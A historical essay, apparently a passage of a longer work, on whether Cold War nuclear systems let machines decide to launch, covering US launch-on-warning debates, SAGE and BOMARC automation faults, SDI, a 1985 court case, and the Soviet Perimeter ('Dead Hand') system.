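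In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command studied the threat of a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching. They called "fire on warning" the best military answer, but "politically unacceptable". They hoped the objections would fade as warning systems improved and the President's procedures became more "streamlined". They also wanted to change the safety rules and the crews' checklists so that the missiles could launch faster.

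None of this required a computer to decide anything. The planners were trying to shorten the time people took. Streamlined procedures would have given a President fewer chances to notice a mistake.

Crews trained to launch on warning well before the option appeared in the war plan. Blair remembered practising it about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, as the new warning satellites came into service. Paul Nitze, a veteran hardliner helping to negotiate arms control with the Soviet Union, had said in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis, though he thought Soviet missiles might force the United States into it. Smith, who by then led the American negotiators, asked the Soviet delegation whether governments should fire on "possibly fallible" signals. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, resented the question and suggested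 that American military manuals assumed the same thing.

### How long did the President have?

Analysts could estimate how long the President had to decide by working backwards from the impact of the first warheads. In 1975 Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND calculated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision. The satellites gave nearly thirty minutes' notice, which left about 23 minutes for officers to assess the warning and reach the President, and for him to decide. A few years earlier, Commander James Martin, a naval officer, had told an advisory committee that the President had about twenty minutes to decide.

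Estimates of the time needed after the decision to launch varied widely. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed fifteen minutes, eleven of them for the launch crews to receive, decode, check and carry out the order. The crews could work faster, but the Air Force had set the interval so that no crew would try to launch before the others had finished preparing. Blair thought the analysts were using an obsolete figure and that the crews needed three minutes at most. The difference between three minutes and fifteen could amount to half the time the President had to decide.

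Builder's group wanted the United States to be able to launch in this way, so that no enemy could count on destroying the silos. But they advised against announcing it as a policy, and they did not think saving the missiles justified such an "awesome commitment". They also asked what standard of proof a President should require, including whether he should wait for confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil.

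The Ford administration preferred to leave Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone". Henry Kissinger replied that the government could ensure that nobody launched the missiles without presidential authority. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it did no harm if the Soviets thought the Americans irrational on this subject.

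Around the same time, Pentagon official Wallace Henderson supported an Air Force plan to launch a test Minuteman in California in response to data from a warning satellite. The demonstration was meant to make official talk of a launch-on-warning capability more believable. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth cancelled it. The test might have looked to the public like a satellite firing a missile, although nothing in the National Security Archive's account suggests that Henderson wanted to launch the missile without a launch crew.

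Pentagon analysts under President Carter were more sceptical in June 1978. They accepted that launch on warning might deter a Soviet strike, but rejected it as a way of keeping the missile force effective. For anyone to have confidence in it, the President and all his possible successors would need to know the warning systems thoroughly. The government would also need a way to transfer authority quickly to another properly briefed person if the President could not be reached. The analysts thought a President could decide in a few minutes, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

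This was close to Wiener's argument about speed. The analysts imagined a President who had full legal power and a working telephone but too little time to use his judgement. For a missing President, they proposed substituting another person and did not suggest a computer.

The option took effect on 1 October 1979 as part of a new edition of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American nuclear war plan. It used only Minuteman missiles at first. That autumn William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, asked Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to have the option cancelled. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. A few weeks later, a false alarm at NORAD strengthened his case.

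Odom had two further objections that would apply even if the sensors were perfect. The plan aimed the missiles at Soviet silos that would already be empty, along with some conventional military targets. And if the President ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first would destroy many of the warheads arriving in the second. The haste might therefore achieve very little, and its supporters could justify the risk of a mistake only if a quick launch achieved something important. The National Security Archive thinks Brzezinski probably never passed the memorandum on.

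Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy kept launch on warning as a prepared option but said it was not policy. In 1981 Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners must remain very uncertain about the American response. Bombers, which could be called back, had to be ready to take off on warning. The directive therefore seemed to rule out launching missiles on warning, but it left the option in the war plan. During the 1980s planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

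By then a President could refuse to launch, but he could not extend the time he had to decide after the satellites' first report. The Pentagon's mid-1981 study had found that he might have no usable time if submarine missiles were heading for Washington.

### What could the air-defence computers do?

The Air Force had turned to computers to respond faster to attacks even before missiles became the main threat. The narrator of an Air Force film in the Computer History Museum's *In Your Defense* (2017) warned that supersonic bombers could arrive from many directions before anyone had worked out their tracks, and by then it would be "too late to act". The Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to collect radar data, track aircraft and direct weapons against them. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* counts 23 linked sites in the United States and Canada. The network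 became fully operational only in 1963, after missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat.

Earnest (1999), in *Stories about SAGE*, gives the most detailed account of how it launched weapons. Les Earnest worked on the system from 1956 to 1960 and had to connect it to BOMARC, a long-range anti-aircraft missile that could carry a high-explosive or a nuclear warhead. A BOMARC launch went roughly as follows:

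1. Radars sent digital data to the SAGE computer, which followed each aircraft automatically.
2. An operator at one of about fifty display consoles assigned a weapon to a target.
3. The computer sent a launch command over land lines to the missile's shelter. The roof rolled back and the missile swung upright.
4. If the missile had also received a complete set of initial guidance commands, it took off. Near the target it used its own radar to aim its final dive.

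In this account, nobody at the shelter has to approve the launch. SAGE could also guide piloted fighters, some of which carried nuclear weapons, by sending commands over a radio link, but the pilot could still refuse to follow them.

SAGE is a good candidate for the non-learning automata that Wiener thought were probably in use in 1960. His university had designed it, and engineers were connecting BOMARC to it in the years just before he wrote. If he meant machines that helped operate weapons, including nuclear ones, he was right. But people decided whether to fight. An operator picked the target, and the President had approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for air defence.

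Presidents may have accepted this because the weapons would explode over North America or its approaches, against aircraft that radar operators could watch for some time. A mistaken launch would have been terrible for the people underneath, but it would not have struck the Soviet Union. However, the National Security Archive (2010) reports that American war plans included the possible use of thousands of air-defence weapons, and that pre-delegation made their deployment more dangerous.

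### Two ways to launch a missile by mistake

BOMARC had a test mode that generated artificial launch commands to check the missile's electronics without launching it. One of Earnest's colleagues noticed that the missiles kept those commands after the test. If someone turned the switch from "test" back to "operate" without first resetting each missile, every tested missile would rise and launch. Boeing, which had designed the controls, changed them soon after hearing of this.

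Earnest's group found the second fault while preparing to convince a government board that nuclear warheads on the newer BOMARCs would be safe. They had to show that the daily chance of an accidental launch from faulty equipment was below a very small limit, and that one deranged person could not launch a missile alone. Commands reached each site by two separate land lines. If the first line failed, a device switched to the second. If both failed, the device stayed connected to the dead second line, amplified any noise on it and treated the result as data.

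Random data will eventually contain any short pattern. The engineers calculated that noise would produce a pattern resembling a fire command after a little over two minutes on average. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the line delivers 1,000 random bits a second and a fire command consists of 17 particular bits. There are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible 17-bit patterns, so the right one should appear about every 131 seconds.

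A real launch also needed the guidance commands, and each additional bit that has to be right doubles the average wait. If those commands added 40 bits in this example, the wait would grow from two minutes to more than four million years. Earnest therefore concluded that the fault could raise a missile but posed no nuclear danger.

A couple of weeks after Earnest reported the problem, both lines failed at a site in Maryland. A missile rose and began its launch sequence, then stopped because it had received no guidance. Earnest did not mention what warhead, if any, it carried. The engineers fixed the problem by making the equipment disconnect when both lines were bad.

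The test-mode fault seems the more worrying of the two. Safety calculations based on random noise do not cover it, because the false commands were complete and correctly formed. An ordinary mistake with a switch would have been enough to trigger it. Hook could have cited the fault as proof that safeguards get checked, since engineers found it by reading through the design, while Wiener could have cited it as a danger that the original designers had failed to imagine.

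Earnest wrote about these events some thirty years later and offered no documents. But he had taken part in them and did not exaggerate the danger of the Maryland incident, which makes his account more believable.

A person at the console could still judge badly. Earnest argued that jamming and decoys would have ruined the computer's tracking in a real attack, so operators would have had their worst information when they most needed accuracy. Chris McWilliams, who had worked at a SAGE console, recalled that small errors in the recorded positions of the radars could make one aircraft appear as several. Gary Odle, a weapons controller at Duluth in the 1970s, remembered exercises in which the defenders "destroyed" about 99% of the attackers. He considered the results a sham because the bombers flew high and slow through the middle of the radar coverage. An officer who trusted those results would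 have made the error that Wiener feared in a machine trained on war games.

### Defences against missiles

Missile defence left even less time for a person to approve each shot. Safeguard, which operated briefly in North Dakota in the mid-1970s, used nuclear interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, a chapter in a technical history of the system, the President first had to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The continental air-defence commander's operations centre then entered a "Nuclear Employment Authority", which cleared the system to use its stockpile.

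Computers could do much of the rest. According to *Data Processing System*, another chapter, the central computer complex connected directly to the radar and to equipment for launching interceptors remotely. Such a connection makes automatic fire possible, but it does not prove that operators could not veto individual shots. The main human decision also came at a different point in Safeguard than in SAGE. For BOMARC, the President gave permission long before any attack, and an operator assigned each target. For Safeguard, he had to act during the crisis, but a single permission could cover a whole battle.

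In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a much larger defence, partly in space. A press article in the files of the Reagan Library (2025) explains why SDI's supporters wanted to attack Soviet missiles in the "boost phase", the roughly five minutes when their engines burn. Each missile could later release up to ten warheads, so a defence that waited might face 20,000 targets and hundreds of thousands of decoys. The defence would have to act within seconds to catch many missiles in the boost phase.

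The officers and the President could not confer within seconds. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, according to newspaper reports, administration officials conceded that a computer might have to decide whether to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the process, and Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that he certainly had not told him. Most SDI designs did not use nuclear weapons, so the computer would not have ordered a nuclear attack. But it might have fired on a harmless space launch or led Soviet leaders to believe that a war had begun.

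Supporters tended to answer a different objection, that the software would fail. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, an advocacy paper, argued that many small computers on satellites and in ground stations would be less likely to collapse than one central machine. That may be true of breakdowns, but it does not show who would have authorised the first shot, and a scattered network could be harder for a person to supervise.

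Congress responded in 1987 with Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act*, which forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let such defences fire in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". A system that fires unless somebody objects would break this rule, because silence is not an affirmative decision.

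The law does not require the President to make the decision, or a person to approve every shot, so a single order at the start of a battle might be enough. It also does not cover the later stages of a missile's flight or mention offensive missiles. Congress did not write a rule on artificial intelligence in nuclear command until its defence act for 2025, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the rule.

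### Clifford Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, arguing that launching offensive missiles on warning was unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the case in 1984, and his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued the appeal the following July. The transcript is in the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985).

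Johnson's definition covered any procedure for firing nuclear missiles in retaliation after an electronic warning but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. Brisson argued that a launch on a false warning would begin a war without Congress, which alone has the power to declare one, and would also hand the President's judgement to a computer. She accepted that Congress could solve the first problem by giving its approval, but said it could not solve the second.

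The second argument needed evidence that a computer would replace the President's judgement. When a judge asked whether the capability existed, Brisson said it did, then agreed it had not been implemented, then said her client might have to amend his complaint. She also told the court he did not intend to call military witnesses about their orders and would rely on what the public already knew.

John Penrose, for the government, argued that launch on warning was a matter for the President and Congress, whether or not it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. He would not confirm that the military was acquiring the capability, but said that if Congress was paying for it, Congress must have approved it. He also imagined a submarine-launched missile reaching Washington in three minutes, or ninety seconds, and asked whether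 the Constitution could forbid the government to prepare a response.

One judge put Johnson's theory more clearly than his lawyer had, describing an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone". Another thought that the ability to respond would be a powerful deterrent. Because the appeal concerned a dismissal, the court had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, and nobody tested them. Quotations from the hearing about computers making the decision are therefore evidence of what Johnson alleged and what worried the judges.

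In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy, and that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. The court therefore did not decide whether a President may delegate the launch decision to a machine.

The documents released since then support about half of Johnson's case. A launch-on-warning option had been in the war plan for almost six years when Brisson appeared in court, and officials had deliberately kept the policy ambiguous. But the decision to use that option was the President's. The documents contain many complaints that he would have too little time to decide, but none that a computer would decide for him.

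### A verdict on the five steps

Detection was the work of machines, for offensive and defensive weapons alike, but it gave no machine the power to fire.

People were still responsible for assessing warnings of missile attack, but nearly all their information came from sensors and computers. In air defence, the computer turned radar signals into tracks, which operators could check using only their displays and other reports.

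The decision to attack the Soviet Union stayed with the President and, in an emergency, with commanders he had authorised. The finding that no computer was given launch authority is firmest here, because officials argued in secret over launch on warning for more than twenty years and kept assuming that a person would decide. It is weaker for defensive weapons, because the President could approve their use before anyone knew what the targets would be.

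People and machines together transmitted launch orders for offensive missiles, and codes limited what a stray signal could do. The SAGE computer itself sent the launch command for the BOMARC air-defense missile after an operator had assigned the weapon. A dead telephone line once produced part of such a command with no operator involved.

The United States did let a computer carry out the last step in launching BOMARC, an anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. A person gave the instruction, and the computer then fired the missile without a launch crew, unlike the Minuteman missiles, which crews fired.

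## Was the Soviet Perimeter system an automatic launch machine?

Perimeter was probably not an automatic launch machine, although Soviet engineers did design a fully automatic version. It was a backup system that used command missiles to send launch orders if an attack had destroyed normal communications. Most of the evidence indicates that a few officers had to set it off, after which machines could do everything else. The popular name Dead Hand suits only the fully automatic version, which would have needed no officers. Some former Soviet officials said this version went into service, but others who were just as well placed to know said it did not.

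There is less evidence than for the United States. According to a note in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book edited by the Russian analyst Pavel Podvig, there was "almost no information" about the Russian command system. Researchers have pieced together even the normal launch procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents, and they disagree about parts of it.

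### The normal launch procedure

Soviet leaders kept tight control of nuclear weapons from the beginning, at first out of technical necessity. Early bombs were stored as components that only specialist crews could assemble, and the first long-range missiles were kept on duty without warheads. According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, crews began to keep warheads on missiles in silos in the second half of the 1960s. From then on, the command system had to provide the protection that storage had given. Gennady Khromov, a former Soviet official, told Podvig that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Outsiders cannot check whether they met that target.

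Rival missile designers meanwhile disagreed about what kind of war the missiles were for, a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the Soviet Union ride out an attack before retaliating. Soviet planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it, because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union and radars on Soviet territory could not give leaders much time.

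The procedure that followed used two separate commands. In peacetime the system physically could not carry out a launch order. The preliminary command would connect its links so that a launch order could pass through, but nothing would fire until the leaders also sent that order.

If satellites or radars signalled an attack, the early-warning system would classify the alarm as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Officers in the early-warning or air-defence forces may have had to confirm the alarm before it reached the General Staff, the military headquarters in Moscow. Podvig thinks the system may have sent a report of a massive launch automatically, with the officers' assessment following later.

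The duty officer at the General Staff would check the alarm and set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary, unlike an American President, could not order a launch alone. If the participants agreed, they would send the preliminary command from terminals called Cheget, better known as nuclear suitcases. They could send it fairly readily because it did not yet order anyone to fire.

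The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Once detectors had confirmed them, the leaders could order a launch or decide against it. Podvig, relying on Khromov, writes that they might have let a single missile or even a single explosion go unanswered, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

The 2001 chapter describes a further safeguard. The supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, there would be no attack to detect, so General Staff officers would have to create the signal by hand, on orders from both him and the defence minister. The early-warning computers could not fire the missiles, but without their signal the supreme commander could not order a launch alone.

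### Would Soviet leaders really have waited?

The 2001 chapter calls launch on warning the main option in Soviet doctrine, but Podvig now argues it was not. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin supported the older view. He had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service in charge of land-based missiles. In December 1992 he told John Hines, an American analyst interviewing former Soviet officials for a Pentagon contractor, that the main aim had been to launch as soon as sensors detected an enemy launch.

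*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a summary of the conversation. Korobushin said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not consider it confirmed until radars tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. A decision took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. He considered the available time more than enough, even if the leaders took over ten minutes to decide.

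By his own figures, less than three minutes would remain before the first warhead landed (14 minutes minus ten minutes, 60 seconds and 13 seconds), and a poor telephone connection could use up that time.

Podvig accepts that the Soviet Union could technically launch on warning but thinks that doing so would have been extremely risky. His account is compatible with Korobushin's if Korobushin was describing what the equipment could do and Podvig was describing what the leaders were likely to order. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving from riding out an attack before retaliating towards "launch from under attack", in which the leaders would still wait for the first explosions but not for the attack to end. Engineers hardened the missiles so that they could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

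### How Perimeter worked

Waiting had an obvious drawback, because the first explosions might kill everyone entitled to give the launch order. Soviet leaders from Brezhnev's time onwards feared that American missiles could do this within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the website of the American journalist David Hoffman. Perimeter gave a reserve command post the means to act for them. Podvig's paper and the 2001 chapter together suggest this sequence:

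1. The leaders authorise the reserve command post to retaliate if they are gone, probably when they send the preliminary command. They can do this before any bomb has exploded.
2. Seismic and other detectors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. Equipment checks whether the post has lost contact with the leaders and with the General Staff's central command post.
4. If all the conditions hold, the post issues the launch order, using its own codes.
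5. Command missiles, which carry radio transmitters, take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. Missiles in silos receive the order and launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too.

The last two steps almost certainly worked. The writer P. D. Smith (2009) recounts in *The Dead Hand* that a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia on 13 November 1984. About forty minutes later, a heavy intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the launch, which seemed unremarkable. It looks like a test in which the first missile transmitted the order and the second launched in response. Such a test could not show who or what would launch the command missile in a war.

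Much of the confusion about Perimeter comes from treating these steps as one. Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the command missiles could launch virtually the whole Russian force "without human intervention". In comments on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig agreed that missiles could leave their silos without help from the crews, but said that this had little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. The American BOMARC also took off without a launch crew, but an operator had chosen its target. Whether Perimeter was an automatic launch machine depends on step 4.

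### Plans to remove the officers

Soviet designers considered at least two ways of making step 4 automatic. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan allowed the leaders to activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If they did not send an order to stop within a certain time, the command missiles would launch automatically. The leaders could cancel the launch after a false alarm, but only if their order got through, and a broken cable could have blocked it. Officials rejected the plan because they saw a chance that nobody would be able to stop the process once it had begun.

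The other approach relied on sensors. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, told Hines that he and his staff designed a trigger that responded to seismic shock, light and radiation. It would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate.

In a Communist Party document from 1985, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that officials had not paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". The top command would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig, who published the passage, concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system.

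### Did the automatic version enter service?

Hines's interviews from the early 1990s contain most of the direct testimony. Burr and Savranskaya put them online in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) and noted that several interviewees believed the automatic trigger was in service, including Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Central Committee's defence department. Rijmenants (2010) summarised Kataev's account on a blog.

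| Witness | Position | Claim about the automatic version | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belyakov | Head of the party's military industry department | Officials had neglected the proposal | Internal document, 1985 |
| Korobushin | In charge of control systems for land-based missiles | In place, but switched on only in a crisis | Notes of an interview, 1992 |
| Kataev | Senior adviser in the party's defence department | Sensors would launch the command missiles once leaders had released a block | Interview, as summarised by Rijmenants |
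| Surikov | Designer of the sensor trigger, by his own account | The chief of the General Staff rejected it | Notes of an interview, 1993 |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military judged such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped work | Interview, as quoted by Burr and Savranskaya |

Korobushin said that light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the system, with "no need for anyone to push a button", even if every leader and command centre were gone. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was not switched on.

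Surikov's account contradicts this. According to Hines and colleagues, he said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected the trigger on the advice of Korobushin, the main witness for the automatic version.

Korobushin may have been describing the design as though it were the finished system. He made the claim while arguing that an American directive of 1980, which suggested early attacks on the Soviet leadership, would have been "futile", so he had reason to make Soviet preparations sound complete. The notes also switch from a system that exists "right now" to one that "would have been" triggered. Because they are an English summary, we can't tell whether he or the note-taker changed the tense.

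Surikov had less reason to invent his account. A designer gains little by reporting that his superiors cancelled his work. He was also not trying to make the Soviet Union look cautious, since he said in the same interview that its basic position was to strike first in a crisis. But he could speak with authority only about his own trigger, and he might not have known if somebody later installed another.

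Hines tried to interview people separately so that they would not influence one another, but he did not always manage it. Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office, and Kataev joined in. In the preface to his thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Hines thanked Kataev and Surikov for helping to arrange several other interviews. He particularly trusted Danilevich, whom other Soviet generals regarded as perhaps the most credible authority on how the General Staff's strategic thinking had developed.

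Belyakov's complaint is the best piece of evidence. He wrote it at the time and for colleagues, so he was not trying to impress foreigners. Perimeter came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which was summarising a magazine article. An official who oversaw the arms industry would hardly have complained that year about the neglect of a fully automatic system if Perimeter had been one. His complaint does not rule out a change of mind between 1985 and the end of the Soviet Union. Podvig goes further, concluding from Soviet documents that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system "has never operated in this mode".

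### What did outsiders learn?

Blair brought the system to wide public notice in October 1993, in a New York Times article headed "Russia's Doomsday Machine". Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, wrote for the same newspaper under the heading "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". The two men disagreed less sharply than these headings suggest. Williams (2009), in *Doomsday Now*, quotes Blair's later description of the system as "semi-automatic" and says Blair was careful to distinguish it from a machine beyond human control. Burr and Savranskaya nevertheless list Blair and the military analyst Steven Zaloga among those who thought the automatic trigger had become operational.

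Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* made the officers in the bunker famous. In a very similar account on the political website Daily Kos (2009), three or four officers worked from a checklist in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow. They could launch the command missiles if the leaders had switched the system on, all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders had stopped, and there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear explosions. According to the same account, the Soviets had drawn up plans to do without the officers but decided that this was too risky.

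These versions agree partly because they share sources. The 2001 chapter relied on earlier work by Blair, Yarynich and Zaloga. Podvig's 2025 description of the reserve command post cites Yarynich's 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation*. Dill (2015), in *C3*, recounts that the scan of the book many researchers now use came from Blair's copy. Blair, Yarynich, Hoffman and Podvig are therefore probably not four separate sources on the officers' role, since more than one of their accounts seems to rely on Yarynich.

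Even so, the case against a fully automatic Perimeter is stronger than the case for it. A 1985 document and two well-placed officials support the view that it was not fully automatic, and Yarynich, who had served in the forces concerned, gave a similar account. The main evidence that it was fully automatic is a set of short interviews with men who agreed that the system was normally off.

### Could the officers refuse?

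Podvig writes that outsiders don't know how much autonomy the operators of the reserve command post had. The number of operators is also uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, summarised a 2009 magazine article as giving authority to "a single man" with a launch button.

The checklist does not settle the most important question, which is whether the officers had permission to launch or an order to launch as soon as the conditions held. With permission, they could have looked at the evidence and decided to wait. If they had an order, they would have been doing little that a relay could not do, although one of them might have disobeyed. Podvig infers that, because the system was not automatic, someone in the chain of command would have made "an overall assessment of the situation". The evidence suggests only that a person had to act, and an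 officer could do that by ticking three boxes without assessing much.

It would also help to know what other information the officers had. A crew that knew only that the ground had shaken and the telephones were dead could not tell an American attack from an accident. If they could still reach a radar station or another command post, they could have asked how many missiles were coming. It is also unclear whether one officer could block a launch, or how long the leaders' permission lasted once given.

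A single accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow is the hardest case. The leaders might have forgiven an isolated explosion elsewhere in the country, but one in the capital could kill them and cut their communication lines, meeting two of the three conditions on the checklist at once. If they had already activated Perimeter during a crisis, all three would hold, and only the officers' judgement could keep the accident from leading to nuclear war.

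The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggests Perimeter may have reduced the human safeguards American officials relied on. According to its summary of Hoffman, Blair felt uneasy that the system "put launch orders in the hands of a few, with so much automation". That unease seems reasonable even if the officers existed and were free to refuse, because they would have had to decide in a bunker, probably believing their families were dead.

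### Did Perimeter make leaders more patient?

Yarynich defended the system as a way of preventing mistakes, and the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) explained the reasoning in Wired. A leader who sees an ambiguous radar signal may feel that he has to fire at once, because he could be dead in fifteen minutes, leaving nobody able to retaliate. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. He can switch it off if the signal turns out to be a flock of geese, and his country will still respond if it is an attack. Explosions at home are also much easier to confirm than launches on another continent.

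Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, said Perimeter's purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", according to the extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. On this view, the Soviet Union built the system partly to restrain its own leaders.

Wiener had warned that fast machines would leave people no time to think, but Perimeter would give a leader more time, because he would not have to launch at once to be sure of retaliation. This argument holds only if he cares more about the certainty of retaliation than about its size. Perimeter would not protect missiles in their silos from incoming warheads, so a leader who wanted to retaliate with most of his force would still want to fire early.

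Soviet planners seem to have accepted heavy losses. Podvig cites a document suggesting that they expected only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country satisfied with that level of retaliation could wait out an attack before launching. Soviet planners had chosen this policy in the late 1960s, many years before Perimeter entered service. The system made the policy more believable to the people who would have to carry it out, because they could expect a launch order to get through even after their deaths.

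It is much harder to show that Perimeter changed anyone's behaviour. The claim that it did rests on Yarynich's and Zheleznyakov's recollections of what the system was for, and neither described a crisis in which a leader switched it on and became calmer. Korobushin described military planners who still wanted to be able to launch as soon as their sensors detected an attack. Perimeter also carries a risk, because a leader who switches it on whenever he feels nervous brings the country one step nearer to a launch when accidents and misunderstandings are most likely.

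### What use was a secret deterrent?

In Kubrick's film, Dr. Strangelove complains that a Doomsday Machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. The same objection applies to Perimeter as a deterrent, because a secret system would not have discouraged American planners who believed they could paralyse the Soviet Union by killing its leaders. Belyakov seems to have understood this, since his proposal included telling the enemy about the system.

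Secrecy did not matter for the purpose Yarynich described, because a Soviet leader needed only to know about Perimeter himself. Secrecy also did not prevent the system from retaliating, and it made the reserve command posts harder to find and attack. Perimeter could therefore serve as insurance for the Soviet government without deterring the United States.

Soviet leaders might have gained something by explaining that they planned to wait for explosions before retaliating, and could retaliate even after losing Moscow. Podvig doubts that American officials would have believed them. When the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, the United States was sceptical. An announcement about Perimeter might have sounded like a bluff, or like proof that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

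### How close was it to Kahn's machine?

The Soviet designs differed from Kahn's Doomsday Machine and from each other:

| Feature | Kahn's Doomsday Machine | Dead Hand, as proposed | Perimeter, as most evidence describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Explosions that sensors detect | Explosions, or the lack of an order to stop | Explosions and lost contact, followed by an officer's action |
| Normally switched on? | Yes | No, only in a crisis | No, only in a crisis |
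| Human decision after the trigger? | None | None | Yes, though the officers' freedom is unknown |
| Can the leaders cancel? | No | Yes, while they can still communicate | Yes, while they can still communicate |
| What it fires | A device that kills everyone | The surviving Soviet missiles | The surviving Soviet missiles |
| Does the enemy know? | Yes, by design | Yes, in Belyakov's version | Not by design |

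Once triggered, Dead Hand would have required no human decision, a feature that Kahn objected to. It would also have been the kind of machine that Wiener described, one that follows its instructions literally.

A commenter on Podvig's website kept asking whether the Soviets had built a giant cobalt bomb like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. Podvig said they had not, but that retaliation with some 200 ordinary warheads would have had much the same effect. He also refused to call Perimeter a doomsday machine, because it did not respond automatically.

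### What does Russia say now?

Russia's published doctrine now explicitly mentions launch on warning. In the 2020 text, as Podvig quotes it, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government extended this condition beyond ballistic missiles to include reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means".

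Both passages permit, but do not require, a nuclear response before anything has exploded, which departs from the Soviet practice Podvig describes. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the response. The geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed, and he believes the basic procedure remains the same. Neither passage hands the decision to a machine. The "reliable data" would come from machines, but someone would still have to judge whether it was reliable.

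Russia has added new buildings and equipment to the command system. In December 2014 it opened a national defence command centre that includes a separate centre for strategic nuclear forces, according to a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). According to Blair, the critical link in the system is a command post under Kosvinsky, a mountain in the Urals, whose very-low-frequency radio signals can pass through granite and reach distant forces during a nuclear war. None of this shows whether an officer still has to launch the command missiles.

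Reports that Perimeter survives rest mainly on statements by retired officers and foreign experts. Thompson wrote in 2009 that it was still armed, while Podvig told him that it was "just another cog in the machine". ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reported only that experts thought it could still exist. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, has called the system Dead Hand. The blog Russian Defense Policy pointed out that he did not explain how anyone would switch it on, or mention the sensors that would let it act alone. His use of the name is therefore poor evidence that the automatic version exists.

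In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, invoked the Dead Hand in a Telegram post during a public quarrel with President Trump. He was making a threat, and he gave no technical information that anyone could check.

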